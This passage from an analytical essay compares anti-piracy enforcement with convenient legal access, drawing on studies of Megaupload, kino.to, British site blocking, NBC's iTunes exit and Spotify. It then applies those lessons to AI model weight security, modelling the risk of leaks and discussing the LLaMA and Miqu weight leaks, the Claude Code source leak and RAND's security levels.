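The threat worked less well for films. *Piracy, Music and Movies* (Adermon and Liang, 2010), an earlier version of the Swedish study, found that sales of digital music rose by 48% and physical music by 27%, with no significant effect on DVD or cinema ticket sales. A later study of graduated-response laws in six countries likewise found no increase in cinema revenue. A pirated song is very similar to a purchased one, but watching a film on a laptop is a poor substitute for going to the cinema, so piracy displaces fewer cinema sales.

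### Closing Megaupload and kino.to

Megaupload was a cyberlocker, a site where people could store large files and share links to them. It reportedly held 25 petabytes of data (25 million gigabytes), much of it pirated films, and accounted for 4% of the world's internet traffic. The US Justice Department shut it down on 19 January 2012 and seized its servers.

The closure affected every country at once, so Danaher and Smith had no unaffected country for comparison. They instead compared 12 countries by how much people had used the site. In December 2011, nearly 17% of Spanish internet users visited Megaupload or its sister site, compared with less than 2% in the United States. If the closure turned pirates into customers, sales should have risen most in high-use countries like Spain.

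Danaher and Smith estimated that the closure of Megaupload raised revenue from digital sales and rentals by 6.5–8.5% over the following 18 weeks for the studios they studied. The study covered only 12 countries, so one or two unusual markets could affect the result considerably. Digital platforms also accounted for only about 7% of world spending on films in 2012, so an 8.5% increase across all of them would have added only about 0.6% to the total.

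A later study of the same closure found that cinema revenue rose for big films but fell for small independent ones. Word of mouth from pirates may have helped the smaller films find an audience, much as song sharing among friends seems to have helped EMI's less popular albums.

The closure of kino.to in Germany had much less effect. The site had received 79% of visits to illegal video-streaming sites in Germany before police seized it on 8 June 2011. Courts later sent six of its managers to prison. In *Catch Me if You Can*, Aguiar, Claussen and Peukert (2018) followed the web browsing of 5,000 people each in Germany, France, Italy and Britain throughout 2011.

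| Group in Germany | Change in visits to pirate sites, compared with the other countries |
|---|---|
| People who had used kino.to | −27% |
| People who had never used it | +0.8% |
| Everyone | −4.5% |

Kino.to users' visits to piracy sites fell by only 27% after the site was shut down, because many users switched to other piracy sites. The decline was strongest in the first five weeks. Aguiar and colleagues found little sign that people turned to legal video, based on visits to cinema websites, paid online services and Amazon's DVD pages. These visits are reasonable signs of interest but don't show what people bought.

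Publicity about the closure may even have encouraged piracy. Among people who had never used kino.to, those who clicked on a news article about its closure increased their visits to pirate sites by about 35%. Almost half of the articles mentioned other pirate sites, and a few suggested that viewers faced no legal risk. However, some readers may have clicked because they were already looking for somewhere to watch films, so the articles may not have caused the whole increase.

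The two closures differed in what they took offline. Megaupload stored the files, so thousands of links on other sites stopped working when it closed. Within days, several competing cyberlockers also stopped letting users download other people's files, apparently to avoid being shut down too. Kino.to mostly linked to files on other companies' servers, with about ten links for each film. A new site could list the same links without uploading any films, and kino.to's estimated advertising income of €150,000 a month gave people a reason to start one.

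Within six months, an old rival and a newcomer, kinoX.to, each had about a third of the visits, and 17 other sites shared the rest. Aguiar, Claussen and Peukert concluded in an earlier report on the case, *Online Copyright Enforcement, Consumer Behavior, and Market Structure*, that this could make the market harder to disrupt, because police would have to close several sites instead of one dominant site.

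### Blocking one site or many in Britain

Governments often can't close a site in another country, but they can order internet providers at home to block it. In Britain, providers mainly blocked sites by refusing to look up their domain names. Users can get around this by going to another pirate site, finding a copy of the blocked site under a new name, or paying for a virtual private network (VPN), which makes them appear to be in another country.

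Courts ordered six internet providers with 98% of the British market to block The Pirate Bay in 2012, 19 more sites in 2013 and 53 more in 2014. *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (Danaher, Hersh and colleagues, 2020) examined all three rounds using records of people's online activity. Because the blocks applied to nearly everyone, the study compared people who had often used the blocked sites with people who had rarely or never used them. The data covered 24,620 individuals for 2014, but only ten groups of users for each of the earlier rounds.

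| | Other pirate sites | Visits to paid streaming services |
|---|---|---|
| The Pirate Bay, May 2012 | More visits to torrent sites, which help users share files directly | No lasting change |
| 19 sites, November 2013 | Fewer visits to cyberlockers, but not to torrent sites | +8% |
| 53 sites, November 2014 | Fewer visits | +7% to +12% |

The percentages apply to people who had used the blocked sites. Visits to the blocked sites fell by roughly 80% or more in each round of blocking. In 2012, though, the heaviest users of The Pirate Bay increased their visits to other torrent sites from about 80 to 103 a month. A separate study of the Dutch block on The Pirate Bay also found no lasting fall in piracy.

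Danaher and colleagues think the later blocks worked because people could no longer switch to a site they already knew. Suppose someone knows three pirate sites and values the trouble of using them at $2, $3 and $4, and the trouble of finding a new one they trust at $12. Blocking the first site adds only $1 of trouble, but blocking all three adds $10, perhaps enough to make a legal service the better deal.

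Alternatively, blocking a large number of sites may have frightened people by suggesting that the authorities were serious. The 2013 results are some evidence against this, because fear should have reduced visits to torrent sites as well as cyberlockers. Several of the blocked sites had linked to files on cyberlockers, so losing those links would affect only the cyberlockers.

The later blocks may have worked partly because pirates had a better legal alternative, since Netflix opened in Britain in January 2012 and was much better established by 2013. The fall in visits to unblocked sites in 2014 is hard to measure because people who used pirate sites unusually often in the three months before a block would probably have used them less afterwards anyway. Danaher and colleagues make no claim about the size of the fall. The finding on paid services is stronger, because heavy and light users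 had similar trends before the block and diverged afterwards.

The 7–12% increase was modest in absolute terms, at about one extra visit to a paid service every four to six months for each affected person. The researchers estimated that the 2014 blocks also brought in 44,000 to 60,000 additional subscribers a month, equal to 2–3% of Netflix's British growth in the following year. They followed people for only three months after each round of blocking, so the effects could have faded later as users found new sites, as happened in Germany.

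Another way to make piracy harder is to target pirated copies of a particular work wherever they appear. One study of e-books examined a company that sent removal notices to websites and had pirated copies removed from search results. Sales of the protected titles rose by 15%.

### Industry money and data

Much of this research depends on the industries that benefit from enforcement. The 2013 version of *Gone in 60 Seconds* thanks three film studios for the Megaupload data. Both that paper and the British blocking study were part of a research programme at Carnegie Mellon University that receives unrestricted gifts from the Motion Picture Association of America. The record industry's international body, the IFPI, paid Danaher to present the HADOPI results and write a non-technical version of them. He also consults for entertainment companies.

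In TorrentFreak's *Pirate Site Blocking Boosts Legal Consumption, Research Finds*, Danaher said the programme guarantees his right to publish whatever he finds in the studios' data. That protects a study once it has begun, but companies can still choose which data to share. Aguiar and colleagues, who found little benefit from closing kino.to, had public funding and used browsing data bought from the research company Nielsen.

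Funding probably doesn't explain why the results differ. The industry-supported researchers also reported that blocking The Pirate Bay had failed, and economists at Uppsala University in Sweden found a larger initial rise in music sales than the HADOPI study did.

### Live sport and lawful sites

Enforcement can also harm people who did nothing wrong. When the US government closed Megaupload, customers who had stored their own lawful files there lost access to them.

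A football broadcast loses most of its value at the final whistle, so a block that takes weeks to arrange is useless. Leagues have therefore sought powers to block pirated streams during the match, which leaves little time to check what else a block will affect and makes mistakes more likely.

Blocking a domain name usually affects one site, but blocking an IP address affects every site that uses that address. Companies such as Cloudflare, which delivers web pages for other businesses, can put many unrelated customers behind the same address.

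In Spain, the football league LaLiga obtained a court order that led internet providers to block Cloudflare addresses during matches in 2025. Lawful websites that shared those addresses became unreachable for many Spanish users. Italy's Piracy Shield system, which gives providers 30 minutes to block a reported address, cut off access to Google Drive in October 2024.

The league benefits from such a block, while other businesses pay part of the cost. Suppose a two-hour block persuades 400 viewers to buy a $10 pass but costs 500 online shops an average of $20 each in lost sales. The league gains $4,000 and the shops lose $10,000. Unless the league has to compensate the shops, it has a reason to ask for the block.

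### Copies that enforcement leaves behind

Reducing piracy, increasing sales and reducing the number of copies are different outcomes, and the measures did very little about the last.

| Measure | Less piracy? | More legal sales or use? | Fewer copies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| HADOPI | Probably. The IFPI cites a 26% fall in the use of file-sharing networks | Yes, for about two years on iTunes | No |
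| IPRED | Yes, for about six months | Yes, for music, for about six months | No |
| Closing kino.to | Slightly, and mostly for a few weeks | Little sign of it | Hardly any, because most files were on other companies' servers |
| Closing Megaupload | Not measured directly | Yes, for at least 18 weeks | On its servers, but not elsewhere |
| Blocking The Pirate Bay | No, users went to other sites | No lasting change | No |
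| Blocking 19 or 53 sites | Yes, at least in part | Yes, for at least three months | No |

Seizing Megaupload's servers did not delete the films that people had already downloaded, and anyone who still had a copy could upload it to another site. Similarly, a study of the American record industry's lawsuits against file-sharers found that people shared fewer files, but that most of the music remained available.

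Enforcement can increase a film studio's income even if every film it sells is still available illegally somewhere, because that income depends on how many people find the legal copy worth paying for.

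## Convenient legal access as a remedy for piracy

Blocking sites and threatening users make an illegal copy harder or riskier to get. A seller can instead make the legal copy cheaper or more convenient. Gabe Newell, co-founder of the games company Valve, which runs the online store Steam, preferred this approach. The Escapist's *Valve’s Gabe Newell Says Piracy Is a Service Problem* quotes him as saying that piracy is "almost always a service problem and not a pricing problem".

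### Turning the claim into a test

GamesIndustry.biz's *Valve* reports Newell's example of a game that a pirate offers anywhere in the world at any hour, while the legal seller restricts it to certain regions, releases it three months after the United States launch and sells it only in physical shops. In that case, the pirate offers the better service, whatever the price.

His evidence was that Russia had become Valve's largest market in continental Europe after Germany, although people had warned the company that Russians would pirate everything, according to MCV's *Valve*. Many Russians were therefore willing to pay for games, but this doesn't show how many of them had stopped pirating, or whether good service or low prices persuaded them.

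Because people can choose between legal and illegal copies, the claim can be tested. If the legal copy becomes cheaper or more convenient, piracy should fall, even if pirate sites stay as easy to use and the penalties don't change. Newell makes the stronger claim that convenience matters much more than price.

### When NBC left iTunes

In 2007 the American television network NBC fell out with Apple over pricing on iTunes. NBC wanted to vary the prices of its programmes, but Apple charged the same for nearly every episode. Apple refused to sell NBC's new autumn season, and on 1 December NBC's older programmes were removed from the store too. NBC had reportedly supplied 40% of the store's video.

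In *Converting Pirates Without Cannibalizing Purchasers*, Danaher, Dhanasobhon and colleagues (2010) compared piracy of NBC's older programmes, which were removed from iTunes, with piracy of ABC, CBS and Fox programmes, which stayed. They recorded daily downloads from Mininova, then the most popular site for finding files on the file-sharing system BitTorrent. In the two weeks after the removal, piracy of NBC's programmes rose 11.4% more than piracy of the others (95% confidence interval, 3.4% to 19.4%). They found no such rise in the same weeks of 2008, so the time of year probably doesn't explain it.

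The increase was about 48,000 downloads a day, roughly twice the number of NBC episodes people had been buying on iTunes. Danaher and colleagues suggest that piracy takes a one-time effort, such as learning to use BitTorrent, and that people who have made this effort then download more than they used to buy.

Suppose a viewer values six episodes at $10, $8, $6, $4, $2 and $1. Each episode costs $3 on iTunes. Pirating one takes 50 cents' worth of trouble, and learning how to pirate takes $15 worth.

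| | Episodes watched | Viewer's net gain |
|---|---|---|
| Buys on iTunes | 4 | $16 |
| Learns to pirate | 6 | $13 |
| Already knows how to pirate | 6 | $28 |

Suppose a viewer buys four episodes of television programmes on iTunes. When the programmes are removed, he learns to pirate and watches six episodes that way. If the programmes return to iTunes, he has no reason to go back to buying them, because he already knows how to pirate.

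NBC's programmes returned in September 2008, and piracy fell by a smaller, statistically insignificant amount. This result fits the example but is hard to interpret, because a new television season was starting at the same time.

The removal also seems to have increased the supply of illegal copies. Over the next two weeks, 147 NBC episodes that hadn't been on Mininova appeared there, including whole seasons of *Saved by the Bell* and *Xena: Warrior Princess*. No such additions came from the other networks. A file on BitTorrent stays available only while someone is sharing it, and the extra demand may have given these old programmes enough sharers to keep them available.

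NBC didn't make up for the lost sales by selling more DVDs, at least on Amazon, where the sales ranks of its box sets didn't change relative to the other networks'.

Two later tests measured how piracy changed when a seller added legal copies. According to MESA's *Streaming Sharing Stealing* (2016), a set of conference slides, it fell by 18% when ABC put programmes on the streaming site Hulu, and by 6.5% when a film studio put older films on iTunes.

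### Free channels for households that pirated

The NBC study mostly captured people who had been paying and lost the chance to. Winning over people who already pirate is a different matter. *The Effect of Subscription Video-on-Demand on Piracy* (Godinho de Matos, Ferreira and Smith, 2017) tested whether legal access can do this with a randomised experiment, which gives much better evidence of cause and effect.

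Researchers worked with a large telecommunications company and 10,225 of its customer households that had used BitTorrent in spring 2014. That December, as a Christmas present, the company gave half of the households 45 days of a ten-channel film and television package that normally cost $13 a month. Viewers didn't have to activate the package, and they could choose anything broadcast in the previous week, much as they would on Netflix.

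The households that received the gift watched 4.6% more television and downloaded 4.2% less data. But they were about as likely as the others to use BitTorrent during the experiment. The estimated difference was half a percentage point, well within the margin of error.

One reason was that the package lacked most of what these households wanted. The researchers used records of BitTorrent downloads to predict the 150 films each household would most like, and on average the package included only 15 of them. The gift reduced piracy more when the match was better. The researchers estimate that a perfect match would have made a household 18% less likely to use BitTorrent. However, even the best-matched household had only 54% of its 150 films in the package, so this figure is largely an extrapolation.

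Even so, 18% is a small reduction for a free service that offers everything a household wants. Godinho de Matos and colleagues conclude that for most of these households, pirating one more film involved practically no expense, trouble or worry. If they are right, the seller can do little more to make the legal service attractive to them.

The experiment may understate the effect, because it recorded whether a household used BitTorrent at all. A household that went from fifty illegal films to one would count as unchanged. For individual titles, the researchers found that households with the gift pirated the films in the package less than other households did, especially popular and highly rated ones. The effect may also be understated because only 65% of the households with the gift ever watched the channels for 90 minutes in a row, while 19% of those without it did so too, because some had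 bought the package themselves.

The researchers also estimated what pirates would pay for a legal service. When the gift included everything a household wanted to watch, it reduced the value the household placed on piracy by about $6.50 a month. A catalogue the size of Netflix's in the United States, about 5,600 titles, would include only half of what these households wanted, so the researchers estimated that they would pay at most $3.25 a month. Netflix charged $7.99 to $8.99 at the time. The estimate is statistically weak and describes some of the heaviest users of BitTorrent, so it is a poor guide to what occasional pirates would pay.

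Most households kept pirating even after the company made legal viewing nearly free and effortless, which is evidence against the idea that piracy is almost entirely a service problem. The results also fit the NBC study's explanation, because all of these households had already learned how to pirate.

The film studios' trade association helped fund the research programme behind the study and some of the work on enforcement. The finding is useful to the studios because it suggests that cheap legal services alone won't solve their piracy problem, but random assignment makes it hard to get such a result by choosing a favourable comparison.

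### What Spotify did to piracy and sales

Spotify's catalogue matches its users' tastes much better than the film package did. It is a large bundle, so it can collect money for songs that people would never have bought one at a time. If a listener who used to pirate everything takes out a $10 monthly subscription, the industry gains $10. If the new subscriber used to spend $15 a month on songs, the industry loses $5, so one converted pirate makes up for two such buyers.

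To find out which effect was larger, Aguiar and Waldfogel (2015), in *Streaming Reaches Flood Stage*, used weekly figures for 21 countries from April to December 2013 and American sales figures up to March 2015. They compared total streaming, sales and piracy as Spotify grew at different speeds in different countries. Comparing individual songs or artists didn't help, because popular music is streamed, bought and pirated more.

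Aguiar and Waldfogel estimated that every 47 streams replaced one unpaid download and every 137 replaced one sale. A thousand extra streams meant about 21 fewer unpaid downloads and 7.3 fewer sales. The music industry lost about $6 from the missing sales, at $0.82 each, and gained $7 from the streams, at $0.007 each, which they call roughly revenue-neutral.

The calculation depends heavily on the payment per stream. The published version, *As streaming reaches flood stage, does it stimulate or depress music sales?* (Aguiar and Waldfogel, 2018), examined several streaming services together and put the average payment at $2.14 per thousand streams. At that rate, it takes 383 streams to make up for one lost sale. The paper again found that the losses and gains roughly cancelled out, but it couldn't separate the effects of the individual services.

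Spotify's growth wasn't a true experiment, and anything else that changed at the same time could affect the estimates. The piracy figures covered only torrents, and Spotify published streams for just the 50 most popular songs each week, so the researchers had to estimate the rest. Waldfogel has also consulted for Pandora, another streaming service. Still, the study supports the service claim better than the household experiment does. It also shows that less piracy may bring the seller no extra money.

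### Late releases and split catalogues

Film companies can't easily copy Spotify, because they make much of their money by releasing a film in stages. Subscription services usually got a film 12 to 15 months after cinemas did, according to Godinho de Matos and colleagues, and pirates especially wanted recent films. MESA reports that releasing a DVD later abroad than at home also reduced sales, by 2–3% for every ten days of delay.

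Music services mostly offer the same songs, so one subscription is enough for most listeners. Video services compete by offering exclusive programmes, so a viewer may need several subscriptions. Suppose a viewer follows three series, each subscription costs $10 a month, and the viewer would pay up to $4 a month per series to avoid the trouble of pirating it. If one service has all three series, the viewer subscribes, because $10 is less than the $12 they would pay to avoid piracy. If each series is on a different service, the subscriptions cost $30, so the viewer pirates all three.

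In this example no company has raised its price or made its service worse, but the viewer now has to pay three times as much. Newell's distinction between price and service isn't much help here, because splitting a catalogue affects both.

News reports often blame catalogues split across services for a revival of piracy. *Old DStv enemy making a comeback* (2026), on the South African technology site MyBroadband, reports that visits to pirate sites rose from 130 billion in 2020 to 216 billion in 2024. It also says that the trend "has accelerated into 2026", which the latest annual figures contradict.

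### Piracy counts for 2025

Most of these figures come from MUSO, a company that measures traffic to pirate websites and sells anti-piracy services. It recorded a 5.7% fall in that traffic in 2024. MUSO's *2025 Piracy Trends and Insights* (2026) reports a further fall of 14.2% in 2025, the steepest since 2020.

| | Visits in 2024 | Visits in 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Television | 96.8 billion | 83.4 billion | −13.8% |
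| Publishing | 66.4 billion | 65.8 billion | −0.9% |
| Film | 24.3 billion | 16.8 billion | −30.9% |
| Software | 14.9 billion | 11.2 billion | −24.5% |
| Music | 14.0 billion | 8.4 billion | −40.3% |
| All | 216.3 billion | 185.6 billion | −14.2% |

MUSO concludes that piracy declines where the legal market gives people what they want. Music and publishing both fit this pattern well. In publishing, manga (Japanese comics) accounts for 73% of piracy visits, and fan translations often appear before the official ones.

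The decline in television piracy is harder to explain this way, because visits fell by almost 14% even though catalogues are still split among many services. MUSO credits site blocking for some of the decline in Britain, and says film piracy may have fallen partly because the 2023 Hollywood strikes left fewer big films to pirate. Since these other causes may have contributed, the annual totals can't show how much of the decline came from better access.

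Live sport is another example of the supposed effect of splitting. By MUSO's figures, pirate visits for live sport fell slightly, from about 9.9 billion to 9.7 billion. MUSO still calls it the fastest-growing part of television piracy, because television piracy as a whole shrank and live sport's share of it rose from 10.3% to 11.6%. Bloomberg (2026) reports that another company, Yield Sec, counted 1.6 billion views on the ten largest pirate sports sites in the first half of 2025, a significant increase on the previous year.

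The fall in music visits could overstate the fall in music piracy, because someone might use a single visit to watch one episode or to download thousands of songs. MUSO's count also leaves out pirate IPTV services, which sell illegal access to television channels over the internet, often through a box attached to the television. If viewers move from free websites to these services, visits fall without any drop in piracy.

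Nobody knows how many people have made that move. TorrentFreak's *EU Research Links Youth Unemployment and Income Inequality to More Piracy* cites an industry-commissioned estimate that 4.5% of people in the EU used pirate IPTV in 2021. *Online Copyright Infringement in the European Union* (Bornas Cayuela, 2026), a presentation by the EU's intellectual property office, has data only on visits to the websites where people sign up, not on actual use.

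The same presentation reports 9.2 visits to pirate sites a month per internet user in the EU, down from 10.2 in 2023. The office also bought its data from MUSO, so these figures don't independently confirm MUSO's. The counts are reasonable evidence that people visit pirate websites less than they did in 2023, but much weaker evidence about piracy overall.

### Access and enforcement compared

| | Measured effect | How long it lasted | Main cost |
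|---|---|---|---|
| Removing NBC from iTunes | NBC piracy +11% | At least two weeks | Lost iTunes sales |
| Free channels for pirates | No clear change in how many households used BitTorrent | The 45 days of the offer | A package worth $13 a month |
| Growth of Spotify | One unpaid download fewer per 47 streams | Measured over eight months | One sale fewer per 137 streams |
| French warnings (HADOPI) | iTunes music sales +22–25% | About two years | About €12 million a year |
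| British block on 53 sites | Visits to paid services +7–12% among affected users | At least three months | Work for internet providers |

The percentages measure different things, so they don't show which approach works better, but they suggest different patterns over time. The effect of enforcement tends to fade when people notice that punishment is rare or when new sites open. The effect of better access can last as long as the seller keeps offering it, although MUSO's figures show that music piracy partly rebounded between 2021 and 2023 despite the streaming services.

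Sellers bear the cost of better access through lower prices or lost sales elsewhere, whereas governments, internet providers and sometimes the owners of lawful websites bear the cost of enforcement. Cheaper legal copies also reach people who would otherwise have gone without, while enforcement tends to leave more people without. However, Godinho de Matos and colleagues warn that much lower prices could leave too little income to pay for new films.

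The two approaches can work better together than alone. In the earlier film example, a legal copy cost $11, including the trouble of getting it, and an illegal one cost $3.

| | Illegal copy | Legal copy | Viewer who values the film at $14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | $3 | $11 | Pirates |
| Enforcement adds $5 to the illegal copy | $8 | $11 | Pirates |
| The seller takes $4 off the legal copy | $3 | $7 | Pirates |
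| Both | $8 | $7 | Buys |

For a viewer closer to switching, one of the two would be enough. Theory therefore doesn't settle whether a seller needs both. Godinho de Matos and colleagues cite a theoretical study by Wu and Chen, who found that selling different versions of a good can either supplement or replace anti-piracy measures.

The evidence for combining legal access with enforcement is indirect. Godinho de Matos and colleagues argue that piracy has to become harder or riskier before legal services can win over many pirates, but they tested only the free service. The British website blocks seem to have worked better once Netflix was well established, but by then they also covered more sites. A proper test would give some households better legal access, some more enforcement, some both and some neither.

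### Who would still want a model's weights

For people who only want answers from an AI model, hosted access is a better substitute for a stolen copy than any film service is for a pirated film. A pirated film plays on an ordinary laptop, but a large model needs expensive processors. Although the stolen file is free, running it would probably cost more than buying the answers, unless the user could keep a rented server busy.

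Visits to software piracy sites fell by 24.5%, which MUSO attributes partly to programs that run in the cloud, because they reduce both the incentive and the opportunity to pirate. Better service explains the reduced incentive, but the opportunity shrinks because the file stays on the seller's computers. AI developers therefore can't tell from this figure how far convenience alone would reduce demand for stolen weights.

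Some people want things from a model that ordinary hosted access doesn't provide. A company may want to retrain a model for its own work, and a hospital may not want to send patient records to a supplier. Developers can meet some of these needs by customising a model on their own servers, or by running it in sealed hardware that the customer controls. Open-weight models meet more of them, so someone with a lawful purpose has reason to want a leaked closed model only if it is much better than the open ones.

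Better service can't win over people who want to escape supervision. Someone planning a cyberattack wants their own copy of the model because a host could notice their requests and refuse them. The host could attract such a customer only by giving up supervision, which is one of the main reasons for keeping the weights private.

Convenient access changes who still wants the file. Suppose 1,000 people would use a leaked model and good hosted access satisfies 950 of them. A film studio would welcome turning 95% of its pirates into customers, but a developer worried about misuse would care most about the other 50, who are likely to include nearly everyone whose requests a host would refuse.

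## How one leaked copy of a model becomes many

Someone who wants to use an AI model without supervision needs only one copy of its weights, from any source. To prevent this, a developer needs everyone who holds a copy to protect it for as long as secrecy matters.

### The chance of at least one leak

Suppose n people or organisations hold a model's weights, and each has a chance p of letting them leak in any given year. If the holders fail independently of each other, the chance of at least one leak in t years is

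1 − (1 − p)^(n × t).

This is the same calculation as in the darknet argument, with time added.

| Yearly chance of a leak, per holder | Holders | Chance of at least one leak in three years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 3% |
| 1% | 5 | 14% |
| 1% | 20 | 45% |
| 0.1% | 20 | 6% |

To get the three-year risk down to 1% with 20 holders, each would need a yearly chance of about one in 6,000.

A single careless holder can account for most of the risk. If 20 holders each have a 0.1% chance of leaking the model in a given year, the chance of a leak within three years is about 6%. If one of them has a 5% chance instead, the three-year risk rises to 19%. The research organisation RAND warns in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that thieves can still get a model if less secure copies of it exist, however well the developer guards the main one.

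RAND interviewed 32 experts for the report, and they disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some said the weights couldn't be secure unless that number fell to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. If each person has a one-in-10,000 chance of leaking the file in a year, the chance of a leak within three years is 26% with 1,000 people and 0.9% with 30. Most work with a model doesn't require reading the whole file, so a developer can give its staff only the model's answers, as it does with customers.

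The weakest assumption in the formula is that holders fail independently. Twenty companies may run the same software or rent from the same cloud provider, so one flaw could expose them all. If all twenty always failed together, they would count as a single holder, and the three-year risk would be 3% instead of 45%. If half of each holder's 1% risk came from a shared cause and half from its own mistakes, the three-year risk would be about 27%. Shared weaknesses lower the total risk for a given p, but they may raise p, because attackers will put more effort into finding a flaw that exposes twenty systems.

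The yearly chance of a leak changes over time, since a new leading model attracts more thieves than an old one. The weights don't have to stay secret forever, because a leak does little further harm once other developers have published models that are just as good.

### How copies multiply after a leak

After a leak, the developer can ask websites to remove the file. Suppose each public copy leads to k new ones per day, and websites remove a share r of the existing copies each day. The number of public copies is then multiplied by 1 + k − r every day, so it grows if k is larger than r.

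Suppose people make one new copy a day for every two that exist. If websites remove 30% of the copies a day, the total grows by 20% a day, and one copy becomes more than 200 in a month. If they remove 70% a day, the total shrinks by 20% a day, and 100 copies fall to about 11 in ten days.

As with Megaupload's films, private copies remain even when the public ones disappear. If five people a day download each public copy in the shrinking case, about 2,500 people will have the file by the time the public copies are gone. If each has a 0.1% chance of uploading it again in the following month, the chance that at least one does is 92%. The developer is again relying on every holder not to share the file, but now it doesn't know who they are.

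Removal is even harder on BitTorrent, because people who already have the link to a file can keep sharing the file after a website deletes the link.

Copies also change as they spread. Toh and Jain point out that people can modify a model, upload the result and let others modify it again, and that each round makes it harder to establish where a copy came from. A compressed or retrained version is a different file from the original, so a website that checks only for exact duplicates won't recognise it.

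The number of copies grows more slowly once most people who want the file have it, and few people may want a very large model because it is expensive to run. Taking down copies can also make the file harder to find, and works best in the first hours, before many people have downloaded it.

### Meta's LLaMA

Meta offered its LLaMA models to researchers on 24 February 2023. According to *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, applicants had to accept a non-commercial licence. Meta reviewed applications from universities, governments, civil society groups and industry laboratories case by case.

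About a week later, someone posted a BitTorrent link to the models on the message board 4chan. CyberScoop reported that several torrents soon carried the models, and that someone had asked Meta to link to one of the torrents from the project's page on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code.

Meta's four leaked models had 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters. At 16 bits per parameter, they total about 236 gigabytes, which takes roughly half an hour to download at 1 gigabit per second. Users put copies on GitHub and Hugging Face, and Meta sent takedown requests. According to Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, one GitHub copy went offline after a notice claiming copyright infringement, and Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, warned people not to upload the weights.

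Meta told Vice that some people had tried to get around the approval process, but defended its decision to share the models with researchers. It later made newer Llama models widely available, so the leaked versions soon mattered less.

The leak of Meta's model is good evidence of how fast a model can spread. It is not good evidence of how well a company can guard weights on its own servers, because Meta had given the file to many outsiders. If 1,000 people received a model and each independently had a one-in-1,000 chance of passing it on in the first week, the chance that at least one would do so is 63%.

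### Mistral's "Miqu"

The next leak came from a much smaller group. Around 28 January 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" posted a model named miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face, and a link appeared on 4chan the same day. VentureBeat reports that people who tried the model found it came close to OpenAI's GPT-4 on one test and noticed that it took input in the same format as Mistral's models.

Within about three days, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that it was a compressed and watermarked version of an old model, leaked by an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access. Mistral had built the old model by retraining Meta's Llama 2 and had given it to a few selected customers. The Decoder reports that in most tests it matched or beat Mixtral, then Mistral's strongest open model.

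Mistral didn't demand that the file be taken down. Mensch commented on the Hugging Face page that the poster "might consider attribution", and the model was still there when VentureBeat published its article. By then someone had also released a version converted back from the compressed format, so removing the original post would no longer have been enough to contain the leak.

A watermark can help a developer find out whose copy leaked, which may make customers more careful next time, but it doesn't stop anyone from using the leaked file. Mistral also had less reason to worry because the model was old and the company was already working on better ones.

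### The source code of Claude Code

In 2026 Anthropic accidentally published the source code of its programming tool, Claude Code (Nolan, *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code*, 31 March 2026). The leak involved software, not model weights. Version 2.1.88 of the tool included a 59.8-megabyte file from which anyone could read the code.

Within hours, people had copied the code to thousands of repositories (project folders) on GitHub, according to Trend Micro. Anthropic blamed human error, withdrew the version and sent copyright notices. GitHub then disabled more than 8,100 repositories, including the first to carry the code and every copy made of it on the site, PiunikaWeb (2026) reports. Anthropic later narrowed its request to one repository and 96 copies, according to APH Networks' *Anthropic Issues Copyright Takedowns to Scrub Claude Code Leak*, citing PCMag.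 That was about 1% of the repositories GitHub had disabled, so the first request was probably much too broad.

Copies remained elsewhere even after the broad request. IBTimes UK's *'More Open Than OpenAI': Anthropic Accidentally Leaks Claude Code* reports that people had put the code on decentralised platforms, where no single company can take it down. Someone had also rewritten it in another programming language, Python. The software writer Gergely Orosz argued that the rewrite didn't violate copyright and that nobody could remove it, though that would depend on how closely the rewrite followed the original.

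Weights would spread more slowly than this code. At 1 gigabit per second, a 59.8-megabyte file downloads in half a second, while the full version of Mistral Large 4 takes hours. However, the smallest compressed version of Large 4 is about the size of the whole LLaMA set, which spread within days. A programmer also can't read weights and write an equivalent version in another language, as they can with source code. But a developer would probably have a weaker copyright claim over its weights than Anthropic had over its code.

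### How many thefts have come to light

RAND counted "at least one known case (and arguably two)" in which one of the best models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing LLaMA and Miqu. In both cases, the developer had already given the weights to outsiders. In autumn 2026, Alper wrote that few thefts of weights were known (*Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, Reuters, in French). By contrast, OpenAI and Anthropic had reported many cases of Chinese companies training models on their models' answers.

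Alper reported on letters that Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, sent to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. Khanna asked the companies for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to illegally access their model weights, and for details of their security. He warned that China could wipe out the American lead in AI by stealing one advanced model, but he did not report a new theft.

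As far as anyone has reported, other break-ins did not reach model weights. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 post on the security of AI companies, describes a hacker who reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and obtained private information about the company's technology. In April 2026, an unauthorised group reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through access Anthropic had given a contractor.

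The lack of known thefts is evidence that stealing closed weights is harder than copying a film, but it is weak evidence of how much harder. Even if ten developers had each guarded a closed model for three years without a leak, we could estimate the difference only roughly.

| Yearly chance of a leak, per developer | Chance that none of the ten leaks in three years |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 97% |
| 1% | 74% |
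| 5% | 21% |
| 10% | 4% |

A record with no leaks would make a 10% yearly chance of a leak unlikely, but it would fit a 1% chance almost as well as a 0.1% chance. The difference between 1% and 0.1% would matter a great deal to a developer planning to share a model with 20 partners.

Some thefts may also remain secret. RAND notes that skilled intruders usually stay in a system for years before anyone finds them. Many of the national security experts it consulted said that most of the well-funded state attacks they knew of had never become public. A spy agency that stole a model would have good reason to keep its copy secret, since publishing it would alert the developer and give the model to rivals.

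A spy agency that secretly stole a model's weights would become another holder of them, and the developer couldn't check its security. Spy agencies lose secrets too. RAND cites 2017 press reports of a serious security breach at the US National Security Agency and a leak of CIA hacking tools. But outsiders can't count secret thefts of weights, so this argument shows only that there could be more thefts than we know of.

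### RAND's security levels

RAND proposed five security levels for model weights, each defined by the attackers it should stop. It also listed measures for each level, which build on those of the levels below.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Limits on who can open sensitive files, and a record of who did |
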